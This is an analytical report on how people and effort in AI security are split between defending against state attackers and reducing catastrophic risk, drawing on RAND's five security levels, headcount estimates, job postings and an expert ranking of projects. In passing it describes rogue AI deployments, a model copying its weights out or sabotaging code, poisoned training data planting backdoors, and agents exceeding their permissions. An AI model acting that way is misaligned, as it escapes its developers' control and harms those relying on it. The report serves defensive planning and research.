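# How AI security divides its people and effort between state attackers and catastrophic risk

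## What AI security covers and whom it defends against

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems, and the computers they run on, from unauthorised use, including unauthorised actions by the AI systems themselves. Engineers at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, do part of this work, as do policy institutes, start-ups and government agencies.

Some people in AI security prepare for state attackers, meaning a government's intelligence or military service, or a group working for one. Others prepare for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whoever or whatever causes it. A single event can involve both, since a state attacker could cause harm on that scale.

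### Meanings of the term

A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what needs defending. People who talk about AI security can have quite different threat models in mind. An insurance company's security team thinks about customer records leaking through the AI assistant the company has bought. A specialist at a frontier AI company thinks about spies copying the model. A safety researcher may think about the model copying its own files to an outside computer, or sabotaging code it writes for the company.

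Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, cite World Economic Forum figures from 2025 showing that 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of an AI tool before deploying it. They write that early researchers dealt mostly with adversarial machine learning, such as crafting images that fool a classifier or corrupting the data from which a model learns, at a time when models did one narrow job inside a larger system. The field took on much more after general-purpose language models arrived. Gekker and colleagues adopt a definition that includes protecting models, testing whether they make cyberattacks easier, writing standards, building AI tools for defenders, and containing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision) that may be malicious.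 They mostly set aside a wider usage that covers AI's whole role in national security strategy.

In their conference talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Dan Lahav and Sella Nevo also use "AI security" broadly, to cover both securing AI and using AI for security. Lahav is a founder of the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, and Nevo is at the US research organisation RAND. Lahav told the audience that Wikipedia had no article on the subject.

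Abbey Chaver, who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, points to a further source of confusion: people in policy have begun to say "AI security" where they used to say "AI safety". She keeps to the older sense of security, the protection of information systems against unauthorised use, and divides the work that matters for very powerful AI into three categories:

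- Securing AI and computing hardware from human attackers. This includes stopping theft of models, controlling who may use them, and verifying what a data centre is computing.
- Securing systems and hardware from rogue AI. This includes ways of using AI labour that a company does not trust, and preventing, detecting and responding to rogue deployments. A rogue deployment is an AI system running or acting without its developer's authorisation, whether it got there by itself or with human help.
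- Responding to AI's cyber capabilities, for example by rewriting the software of critical infrastructure so that attackers with AI tools find fewer flaws in it.

Chaver's scheme groups spies, terrorists and thieves together as human attackers, so it does not separate states from everyone else. It also does not sort by how bad the result would be. But she suggests that people choose a problem partly by which attacker worries them most, and adds that much of the work helps against rogue AI, hostile states and terrorists alike.

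### Weights, integrity and insiders

Much of the debate concerns model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND (2024) focused its AI security report on weights because a single file holds the result of so much spending. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A model's design is also worth stealing, but it is harder to guard because more employees need to know it and an engineer can leave with it memorized.

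Security specialists distinguish the confidentiality of a model from its integrity. A thief who copies the weights breaches confidentiality. Someone who plants examples in the training data to make the model later act as an outsider wants breaches integrity, and the company still has its model but can no longer trust it. RAND limited its 2024 report to theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and left integrity and availability (keeping the system running) to others. Chaver lists both the integrity and the confidentiality of models among her priorities. The difference matters for staffing because a model that is protected from copying may still have been tampered with during training.

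An insider threat is harm done by someone, or by an AI system, that already has legitimate access. Nevo gives an example in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Suppose a chief executive gives 50 employees permission to read the weights and is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. The chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third, so the chance that somebody does is nearly two in three. The 98% is illustrative, not measured, and the calculation assumes that the 50 people act independently. The example still explains why RAND wanted fewer people to have direct access, and wanted those who work with the weights to use software that makes copying difficult. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary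 or unworkable.

An AI system can also be an insider. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study on protecting the know-how behind models, defines unauthorised acquisition by what happens to the information, regardless of the person's credentials. An employee who is allowed to read a file acts without authorisation when he passes it to a competitor. By the same reasoning, a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase acts without authorisation if it sends that code elsewhere. The study itself raises a milder version, in which an internal AI tool reveals restricted information to staff not cleared to see it.

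### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security personnel and staff of frontier AI companies. It listed 38 ways to obtain model weights and estimated which attackers could carry out each one. To give companies and governments a common scale, it defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which match five classes of attacker. The resources in the table are rough upper bounds for a single operation.

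| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money and skill but more access |
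| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL3 is the first level meant to defend against insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. Insiders and criminal gangs share a level because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap.

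Defence against states begins at SL4 and changes the character of the work. Eight of the 38 attack methods were probably out of reach for everyone below the state classes. Because a state may hold many software flaws that nobody else knows about, RAND asks for four independent layers of defence at SL4 and eight at SL5, compared with two at SL3. A system at one of the lower four levels "can likely" stop the attackers that level covers, while a system at SL5 need only plausibly do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve for the time being, and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

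The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder the top operations of the strongest states. The upper levels are therefore best read as informed targets. They are nonetheless widely used, and Chaver notes that frontier AI companies refer to the RAND report in their safety policies. For policymakers, Lahav and Nevo summarize SL3 as security against non-state attackers and SL5 as what it would take to be secure against China.

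The scale ranks attackers by their resources, not by what they would do with a stolen model, so a state that wants to save on research calls for the same defences as a state that wants a weapon. It has no class for an AI system acting on its own. The insiders in RAND's definition are people, such as disgruntled employees.

### Four cases

Sorting a few cases by attacker and by outcome shows how far the contrast between state attackers and catastrophic risk holds.

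| Case | Attacker | Outcome | State attack? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state copies a model for profit | A state | Lost revenue and a lost technical lead | Yes | No |
| A state steals a model, removes its safeguards and races ahead | A state | Possibly mass death or loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| A model runs outside its developer's authority | The AI system, alone or with human help | Anything from wasted computing time to loss of control | Only if a state is behind it | Yes, if the system is capable enough |
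| A criminal extorts a company | A criminal group | Money and disruption | No | No |

Copying for profit is the most familiar kind of AI espionage. Lahav and Nevo mention OpenAI's claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used distillation, which means querying a model through its public service and training another model on the answers. The claim was a competitor's allegation against a company, so it is a better example of the method and motive than of state espionage. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo acknowledged that a stolen model loses some of its competitive value as newer ones appear, though the thief might still gain years. He was more worried about abuse, because if someone can do something terrible with last year's model, they can still do it after a better one is released.

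A state that steals AI technology and races its rivals is both a state attacker and a source of catastrophic risk. A thief who runs the weights on their own machines escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away the model's refusals. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (2019), Zabel and Muehlhauser argue that theft could lead to catastrophe in two ways. It raises the odds that a malicious or incautious group is the first to deploy transformative AI, and it intensifies the race between rivals, who may deploy before they have done enough research and safety checks. They add that even a developer with a comfortable lead will spend longer on checks if it is confident that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime.

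This forecast depends on the model being dangerous enough for its theft to matter. Zabel and Muehlhauser called it a common view among people who had studied the question for years, though they still disagreed about the details and the size of the risks. If it is right, an engineer who keeps a foreign intelligence service from stealing the weights both protects her employer's profits and reduces catastrophic risk. A count that assigned each security worker to either state defense or catastrophic risk would misclassify her.

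A rogue deployment may involve no human attacker, but some defences against spies still help. RAND's SL4 includes a limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. This would slow both a thief and a model copying itself out, although RAND's experts disagreed about how well such limits work. But an AI system that does unauthorised work on its developer's own computers doesn't need to send the weights anywhere. Catching it requires measures that Chaver lists separately, such as monitoring how the company's computing power is used and keeping secure logs of misbehaviour.

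Extortion for profit fits neither category, state attackers or catastrophic risk. RAND cites the SamSam ransomware, which had reportedly earned its makers $5.9 million by 2018 by exploiting software flaws that had been public for years. Protecting against such attacks is ordinary corporate security. But an extortion case can become relevant to defense against states if the gang steals something a state would pay for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who cannot use stolen know-how may sell it to someone who can.

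### The call for security workers

The public appeal for people to do this work grew out of Open Philanthropy's failure to find a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded. It began looking in February 2018 and still had not found one when Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, wrote the appeal in 2019. Senior people in the profession told them that talented experts were in such demand that they could run large teams for six- or seven-figure pay. The job was also unusual because it involved drawing up new threat models, including targeted attacks by states, and few careers in security prepare anyone for that.

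In 2019 they estimated that there was demand for roughly 3 to 15 security experts in roles devoted to global catastrophic risk, mostly in AI. They thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and at least plausible that it would exceed 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them intensified sharply. Their plan for preventing catastrophe included defence against state attackers, and they hoped to recruit people who already cared about catastrophe partly because they expected such people to focus more on that defence.

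In May 2022, a security team member at the AI company Anthropic and an AI governance researcher renewed the appeal. They considered ordinary criminals difficult to defend against and state hackers extremely difficult, and they left open whether a company developing very powerful AI could keep state hackers out.

RAND's 2024 report was more specific about staff. SL3 calls for a security team with experience of advanced persistent threats, the long-running intrusions typical of state groups. SL4 calls for a team that has dealt with intelligence agencies and can find unknown software flaws itself. Chaver, writing later, looks for recruits with similar backgrounds, especially mid-career engineers from frontier AI companies, large cloud providers and national security. She wants some of them to work on rogue deployments, which she thinks few people outside the AI safety community are likely to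 work on.

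## How many people do the work

Nobody keeps a register of the people who work in AI security. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI policy, studied how the US government could call on these specialists in a crisis. It found that companies are reluctant to disclose their in-house expertise, partly because a cluster of specialists can reveal what a company plans to develop next. Its interviews indicated that even the government has no complete database of AI security specialists who hold security clearances.

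Chaver tried anyway to count the people whose security work addresses catastrophic risk, so her figures leave out most of the security profession.

### Chaver's count

Chaver listed the organisations working on each problem and then estimated how many people at each contributed to relevant projects. She excluded work that is mostly machine learning research, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). She called the investigation relatively shallow and presented the conclusions as her own, not her employer's. She published the result between July 2025, when the White House released an AI Action Plan that she mentions, and mid-February 2026.

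Her estimates cover 12 areas of work.

| Threat | Area of work | Contributors | Priority for Chaver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attackers | Preventing theft of model weights and algorithms, for example by putting SL5 into practice | 30–40 | Yes |
| Human attackers | Protecting the integrity of models, for example by filtering training data | 30–50 | Yes |
| Human attackers | Controlling who may use or train powerful models, including stolen ones | 2–10 | Yes |
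| Human attackers | Verifying what data centres are computing | 20–30 | Yes |
| Human attackers | Red-teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses | 200 | No |
| Rogue AI | Using AI labour that a company does not trust | 5–15 | Yes |
| Rogue AI | Preventing, detecting and responding to rogue deployments | 1–5 | Yes |
| AI's cyber capabilities | Measuring how well AI systems can hack, with benchmarks and decoy targets | 70–80 | No |
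| AI's cyber capabilities | Recognising the use of AI in real attacks, and reporting incidents | 5–10 | No |
| AI's cyber capabilities | Securing critical infrastructure | 150–200 | No |
| AI's cyber capabilities | Securing code that AI systems write | 120–150 | No |
| AI's cyber capabilities | Helping people tell real content from fake, for example with watermarks | 150–200 | No |

Chaver wants more people to work on five priority problems. She estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced them with existential risk in mind, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. She puts their combined effort at the equivalent of 40 to 60 people working full time (full-time equivalents, or FTE). That averages a third to a half of a full-time job per person, though the 120 who "have worked" on the problems may include some who have since moved on.

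The five problems correspond to six rows, because model theft and model tampering have a row each. The six rows sum to between 88 and 150 people, and the midpoint of 119 agrees with her total of 120. Without the integrity row the range would be 58 to 100, so she must have included it. The row of 200 fits red-teaming, the one area of defence against human attackers that she considers well staffed.

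| Group of rows | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Human attackers, without red-teaming | 82 | 130 |
| Rogue AI | 6 | 20 |
| Subtotal: priority problems | 88 | 150 |
| Red-teaming | 200 | 200 |
| AI's cyber capabilities | 495 | 640 |
| All 12 rows | 783 | 990 |

At the midpoints of the estimates, the priority problems have about 13% of all contributors and rogue AI has about 1.5%. The totals probably overstate the number of individuals, since one person can contribute in several areas. Chaver notes some overlap between the people who secure AI-written code and those who work on untrusted AI labour. The smallest estimates are also sensitive to omissions. If she missed one team of five working on rogue deployments, the true figure would be six to ten, above the top of her range.

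The larger groups have support that the priority problems mostly lack. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, is among the organisations working on critical infrastructure, AI-written code and telling real content from fake. Chaver also expects the US government and a fund set up by OpenAI to put more money into coping with AI's cyber capabilities. For the priority problems, she finds that policy research is the most mature part of the field, but few organisations outside the frontier AI companies turn proposals from that research into working technology.

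Chaver's 40 to 60 full-time equivalents falls between the 25 and 75 security experts in Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 forecast. The figures are only loosely comparable, because Zabel and Muehlhauser forecast demand for security experts, while Chaver counted work already under way, including policy research.

### Which attackers the 120 work on

A follow-up post, *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, describes the attacks that each kind of work should prevent. States appear in all four of the priority areas that concern human attackers:

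- **Theft.** A state or another well-resourced thief copies a model that can improve itself, runs it without adequate controls and loses control of it. In other scenarios a state uses the stolen model to establish a lasting dictatorship, or terrorists use one to build a bioweapon.
- **Integrity.** A state puts text on the public internet so that models trained on it write vulnerable code when they are used in a particular country. Or a government orders its own AI company to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret signal sets off.
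- **Control over use.** A state steals a model that its developer has not released and uses it in a biological or cyber weapons programme.
- **Verification.** Governments want a treaty to slow down AI development but cannot check whether the other side is keeping to it, so they go on racing.

The 82 to 130 people in these areas are therefore working on state attackers and on catastrophic risk at the same time.

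Chaver's midpoint estimates put 106 people on the priority problems that involve human attackers and 13 on those that involve rogue AI, a ratio of about eight to one. At the extremes of her ranges, the ratio could be as low as four to one or as high as 22 to one. She doesn't give full-time-equivalent figures for each problem, but if the people working on rogue AI spend the same share of their time on it as the others spend on their problems, their work adds up to between two and ten full-time posts.

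She thinks rogue AI attracts so few people partly because it lies somewhat outside what policymakers are willing to discuss. But the two groups overlap. *Key problems in AI infrastructure* lists a model copying itself out of a company among the dangers that protection against theft should prevent. One project it suggests is mapping how a model could do this at a company with SL3 or SL4 defences. Anyone who took up that project would belong in the row for theft but would be working on rogue AI. Work on rogue AI also involves human attackers, because a rogue deployment can begin with a person, such as an employee or a thief who has copied the model.

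The estimate also depends heavily on which researchers Chaver considered relevant. According to the follow-up post, academic research on creating and detecting backdoors is popular, and the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, encourages it through its TrojAI project. Yet Chaver estimates that only 30 to 50 people do any work on integrity. She presumably left out academics whose experiments had no clear connection to catastrophe. Someone who counted more of that research as relevant could reach a much higher number from the same list of organisations.

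### Security teams inside companies

Chaver says she probably missed independent and non-public research. The bigger omission is likely the security staff at frontier AI companies, even though she calls a security job there the most direct way to work on her priority problems.

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024, Jeffrey recalled that in 2022 he and one colleague were Anthropic's only security staff, and both worked part-time. By the time of the talk, the team had grown to a few dozen people under a security chief with long experience at Google, and it was due to double soon. Jeffrey left Anthropic in 2022 and now directs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, so his figures for 2024 are a well-informed outsider's understanding.

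If "a few dozen" meant 36 people and the team did double, Anthropic alone would have had 72 security staff, more than Chaver's FTE estimate for all five priority problems across all organisations worldwide.

Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. Chaver looked for people who had significantly advanced the field. A company's security team also manages passwords and laptops, protects customer records and deals with phishing emails, and most of this work was routine long before people worried about catastrophic risk from AI.

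But Chaver's count leaves out routine security work, so it is too low, perhaps by several times, as a count of the people who keep weights away from a state. A company cannot reach SL5 without all the measures that stop amateurs and criminals. The hacking group Lapsus$, which Jeffrey describes as not much more than a group of teenagers, got into the chipmaker Nvidia by deceiving people, without advanced tools. It took source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. A state could use the same method, and the staff who do the routine work are the ones who would stop it.

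Adding these teams to the count would also widen the gap in staffing between work on human attackers and work on rogue AI, since most of their daily work is about human intruders. The gap would widen by less than the teams' full headcount, because staff who monitor a company's network could also notice an AI system sending data where it should not.

Only a rough figure is available for the other frontier AI companies. LawAI writes that companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend), safety and security, but it does not say how many work on security. For comparison, IBM, an older technology company, has over 200 researchers on its security research team, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Leadership Team* page. The team covers several fields, including cryptography and cloud systems,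 so it is unclear how many of its researchers work on AI.

Jeffrey guessed that reaching SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate. That need not mean a third of the staff, since much of the money could go on special hardware and buildings.

### The cybersecurity profession

About 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide in 2024, according to *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) by ISC2, a professional association that surveys the field every year. That is about 46,000 people for each of Chaver's 120.

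That ratio is a poor guide to how many people AI security needs, because most of the 5.5 million protect hospitals, banks, shops and government offices, which need protection too. Still, recruitment could change the field quickly. If one cybersecurity worker in 10,000 moved to the priority problems, that would add 550 people, more than four times the number Chaver found. But few of the 5.5 million have the background she is looking for, such as experience securing AI infrastructure or defending against intelligence agencies.

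In 2024 ISC2 also reported a worldwide shortage of 4.8 million workers. It calculated this by asking how many people organisations needed to be properly secure and subtracting the number they had, so the figure is not a count of vacancies. ISC2 dropped the estimate from its next study, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), because respondents had come to see missing skills as a more important problem than missing people. AI was the most common skills gap, named as a pressing need by 41% of respondents. That 41% includes people who want to use AI tools in their own work, so it is a poor measure of demand for people who can protect a frontier model.

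In the study, 33% of respondents who work in cloud services, one of the industries where Chaver hopes to find engineers, said their organisation had laid off cybersecurity staff in the past year, against 24% across all industries. These figures don't show what share of staff lost their jobs, but some engineers with useful experience were probably looking for work, which is some encouragement for anyone trying to recruit.

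### The AI safety field

The AI safety field is much closer in size. A 2025 count found about 1,100 full-time equivalents, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author had estimated 400 in 2022. He used a method similar to Chaver's, finding organisations through web searches and estimating each one's staff from its website.

Her 40 to 60 FTE would equal about 5% of that field, although some of the people she counted work for organisations that are not on the list. Five organisations on the list are classed as AI security and have 21 FTE in total. Two more are classed as AI control, which deals with AI systems that their developers do not trust, and have 11 FTE in total. The AI control figure is consistent with Chaver's estimate of 5 to 15 contributors on untrusted AI labour, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because both authors probably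 started from the same few well-known organisations.

The 2025 count is too high in some places and too low in others. One reader pointed out that it covers the staff of organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses academics who do similar work under another name. A researcher at one of the listed institutes thought that only about a quarter of its 25 FTE worked on the risks in question. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. It lists a total of 85 technical FTE at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while LawAI speaks of hundreds. The count probably also leaves out these companies' security teams.

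### Government institutes

The same list puts the UK AI Security Institute at 75 FTE, with 50 on technical work and 25 on governance. It puts the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at 10, while LawAI, which interviewed people in and around government, reported slightly over 20. This twofold difference for a small public body suggests that the estimates for secretive companies are very uncertain.

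Only some of these people work on security. CAISI's technical staff include specialists in biosecurity, machine learning and cybersecurity. They spend much of their time testing what models can do, though they also study backdoors and the security of AI agents. Twenty people is a small number for this work, given that one of LawAI's interviewees considered CAISI the US government's leading group for assessing AI systems.

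Other parts of the US government have relevant staff, but LawAI could not count them. The National Security Agency (NSA) defends sensitive government networks, breaks into those of foreign states, and has its own AI Security Center. Its work is secret, so the people with the most experience of state attackers may be the most likely to be missing from public counts, which affects the comparison between threats. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for an AI Corps in 2024, but a number of them have since resigned or accepted an offer to leave.

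LawAI's interviews also suggest that retraining government staff would take some time. The government has many skilled cybersecurity staff, but few who understand both cybersecurity and AI, and one interviewee described an acute shortage of people who can manage projects combining the two. Hiring from outside is also difficult, because federal pay stops at six figures while top researchers at frontier AI companies can earn seven or eight. Many AI specialists in the United States are also foreign citizens, who cannot get the security clearances often needed for work against foreign intelligence services.

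The attackers are far more numerous, if one estimate is correct. Lahav and Nevo said in their talk that China directly employs over 100,000 hackers, not counting those at private firms. They attributed the number to interviews with people from the intelligence community, and outsiders cannot check it. These hackers presumably work against every kind of target, so comparing them with the 120 people in Chaver's count would be misleading. The number China assigns to attacking AI companies would be a better comparison, but it is not public.

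### What job advertisements add

Companies that keep their headcounts private still advertise jobs, and those advertisements are some evidence of which kinds of security work they want to expand.

Employers in the United States posted 235,786 cybersecurity jobs from January to September 2026, according to the *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) by CyberSN, a staffing firm. That was 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025, which had been an unusually strong year. Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) reports that advertisements for AI security engineers more than tripled to about 2,400, which is still only about 1% of the total.

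Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026) gives the exact increase in postings for AI security specialists as 268.3%, which implies about 650 such postings a year earlier. But the share of all cybersecurity postings that mention AI or machine learning fell from 15.1% to 14.6%. Because the total also fell, the number that mention them dropped from about 48,000 to about 34,000.

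Even 2,400 postings would be a lot of people compared with Chaver's count, but most of these engineers probably won't work on frontier models. A bank that hires one is likely to want its customer data kept out of an AI assistant, and a hospital may want something else. Scott Beale, ISC2's chief executive, said in October 2026 that banks and hospitals describe such jobs very differently and that companies lack guidance on how to advertise them (Infosecurity Magazine, *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*, 2026). The job title alone doesn't show whether an employer is worried about a criminal, a foreign state or the AI system itself.

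CyberSN also cautions that it counts job postings, not people. An employer can withdraw a posting without hiring anyone, hire several people through one posting, or move its own staff into security after an incident without posting a job.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI and Anthropic are pulling in different directions* describes a study of about 1,080 open job postings, roughly 670 at OpenAI and just over 400 at Anthropic. OpenAI was hiring mainly for computing infrastructure, work with governments and the military, tools for software developers, and trust and safety. Anthropic's postings covered AI research, applied research and security, with an emphasis on the behaviour of AI systems and threat modelling for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

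Anthropic's emphasis suggests concern about catastrophic outcomes, though more from people misusing a model or models misbehaving than from spies stealing one. The article gives no separate number for security posts at either company, so the evidence doesn't show much more than that. A company with 670 openings may also just be growing faster than one with 400.

Pierguido Iezzi, cybersecurity director at the vendor Zenita Group, explained the findings to Help Net Security. He argues that the defining threat of the decade is the slow manipulation of companies' AI agents, which he says standard monitoring tools miss. A security vendor has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Iezzi said his team did not compile comparable job postings data for other AI developers because they publish their vacancies in such different ways, so the study leaves out Google DeepMind and all the Chinese companies.

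### Former intelligence officers

The clearest sign of hiring against state attackers is that AI companies and chipmakers are recruiting former intelligence officers to protect them from espionage, according to *Help wanted*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times. Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring, told Reuters that counter-intelligence jobs are new at frontier AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have openly advertised more of these jobs in the past couple of years. Most pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year. A recruiter in the field said the head of security at a large company can earn $1 million to $4 million, depending on stock awards.

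The job descriptions are fairly specific about the attackers. Anthropic wanted a threat-intelligence engineer to track sophisticated adversaries, and told applicants that it was one of the world's most interesting targets for states and advanced criminals. OpenAI wanted a senior investigator with counter-intelligence skills. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, advertised for an intelligence officer in Taiwan with at least ten years of counter-intelligence experience. The officer would look for insiders involved in espionage, sabotage or terrorism.

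Some of the best-known recruits are advisers or board members, not members of security teams. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee in June 2024. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director, sit on the national security advisory council that Anthropic launched in August 2025. They can influence a company's priorities and help it reach officials in Washington, but they add very little to the number of people who do the daily security work.

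Reuters gives no total for the counter-intelligence posts. Several of the people who told Reuters that demand was strong make their living from it. For example, Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a risk management firm, said that demand exceeded the supply of people with relevant experience. The advertisements and salaries are better evidence of demand, because companies are unlikely to offer half a million dollars for skills they do not want.

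The companies mainly hope to prevent the theft of trade secrets and the blackmail of executives. Those are commercial losses, but an officer who exposes a spy inside a frontier AI company could also stop the theft of a model capable of mass harm. That officer would be little help against a rogue deployment with no human behind it, because the skills that companies value in these recruits apply only to people. One such skill is recognising when an apparently chance meeting at a gym is an attempt to befriend or blackmail an employee.

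Even espionage competes with other work for a security chief's time. Aernout Reijmer, who ran security at ASML until September 2025, said that his profession's top priority has been to counter hacking by AI and to protect data as companies adopt AI tools, so boards pay less attention to the risk that a spy will get close to an executive. He estimated that 90% of the companies he knows ignore that risk completely because it sounds to them like a James Bond film.

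## What experts rank as most important

Headcounts and job advertisements show where people work now, but not where more people would do the most good. In three studies from 2025 and 2026, experts gave their priorities. One study covered projects in AI security, another technical research on making AI reliable and secure, and the third the harms AI might cause. Because the questions differ, model theft by a state can rank first in one study and much lower in another, even among experts who hold the same views.

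### A workshop on AI security projects

Gekker and colleagues, whose July 2026 agenda comes from the security company Irregular, RAND and several other organisations, invited 30 people to scoping interviews and conducted five. They used the interviews to draw up 60 candidate projects, which they took to a workshop of 14 experts: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants proposed more projects, and the researchers merged duplicates, leaving 68. Each participant then rated the projects from 1 to 5 for their importance to AI security, and could skip any.

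Another seven experts, out of about 20 invited, estimated how much effort each project would take, including the difficulty of coordinating the organisations involved. Two researchers also searched public sources for existing work on each project.

The experts almost certainly gave these ratings before the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents attacked outside systems without authorisation. Gekker and colleagues do not date the workshop in their account of the method, but they describe the field as of early 2026, and the scoring had to come before the writing, peer review and July publication.

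These are the ten projects with the highest importance scores, after Gekker and colleagues merged two closely related entries on sharing information. The last column was added for this report and sorts the projects by attacker, based on each project's description.

| Rank | Project | Importance score | Main attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI | 46.89 | States |
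| 2 | Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports | 46.75 and 37.89 | States |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | The AI system |
| 4 | Confidential computing, which protects weights and code in special hardware while they are in use | 42.73 | No single attacker |
| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code | 41.00 | No single attacker |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships to pay for security | 38.50 | States |
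| 7 | Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | No single attacker |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware module for model weights | 35.54 | No single attacker |
| 9 | Mathematical proof that an AI system cannot take certain actions, such as copying itself out | 35.20 | The AI system |
| 10 | Risk management framework for AI agents | 33.14 | The AI system |

Three of the ten items are mainly about states and three are mainly about the AI system. Sorting them takes some judgement. Partnerships count as defence against states because Gekker and colleagues want public money for protections that companies facing state attackers cannot justify commercially. An AI agent that exceeds its permissions is hard to classify because it may be acting on its own, or an outsider may have hijacked it.

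Participants rated how much a project would advance AI security, so the scores don't directly measure concern about catastrophe. A participant could have given deterrence a 5 because it might prevent a war or because it might protect an American commercial lead.

### How much first place is worth

Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them to produce the scores in the table. They chose these values to match the wording of the guide participants had used. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4, and a project that a few people consider vital can score higher than one that everybody considers very important.

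Deterrence benefited from this. If participants gave whole-number ratings, its published average and standard deviation fit only one set of nine ratings, with four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2, for a plain average of 4.0. By the same calculation, at least six other projects have higher plain averages, including confidential computing at about 4.4 and threat intelligence sharing at 4.3. If one of the four 5s for deterrence had been a 4, its score would have dropped to 36.89, and it would have come seventh among the unmerged entries.

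The experts also disagreed more about deterrence than about the average project, with a standard deviation of 1.12 in its original ratings against an average of 0.89 for all 68 projects. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that small groups make the scores sensitive to individual judgements. The evidence for ranking deterrence among the top projects is therefore stronger than the evidence for ranking it first.

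### The same projects ranked by value for money

To estimate cost-effectiveness, Gekker and colleagues used this formula:

Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project. If three groups already work on a problem, a newcomer gets credit for a quarter of the progress. Neglected work therefore scores higher, though the formula counts a large programme the same as a small one and leaves out work that companies and governments keep secret.

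| Rank | Project | Cost-effectiveness score | Main attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI security resource hub | 2.29 | No single attacker |
| 2 | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 1.27 | No single attacker |
| 3 | Incident response plans | 1.00 | No single attacker |
| 4 | Risk management framework for AI agents | 0.84 | The AI system |
| 5 | Threat modelling of AI attacking the infrastructure that hosts it | 0.65 | The AI system |
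| 6 | Sharing information, here mainly protocols for reporting incidents | 0.59 | No single attacker |
| 7 | AI security standards | 0.54 | No single attacker |
| 8 | Analysis of how AI's hacking abilities could affect society | 0.53 | No single attacker |
| 9 | A standard vocabulary for AI security | 0.51 | No single attacker |
| 10 | Government background checks for sensitive staff | 0.48 | Human insiders |

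The published list leaves out auditing, which scored 1.74, because auditing was already on the importance list. Threat modelling of AI attacking its own host is therefore fifth on the published list but sixth by raw score.

None of the three projects aimed mainly at states remains, unless background checks count as one because some insiders are spies. One of the three projects about the AI system remains, and the threat modelling has joined it, making two.

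Deterrence scores only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. Dividing its importance by that figure gives about 260 for effort and existing work combined, compared with about 45 for the threat modelling. Deterrence's lead in importance is far too small to offset this nearly sixfold difference.

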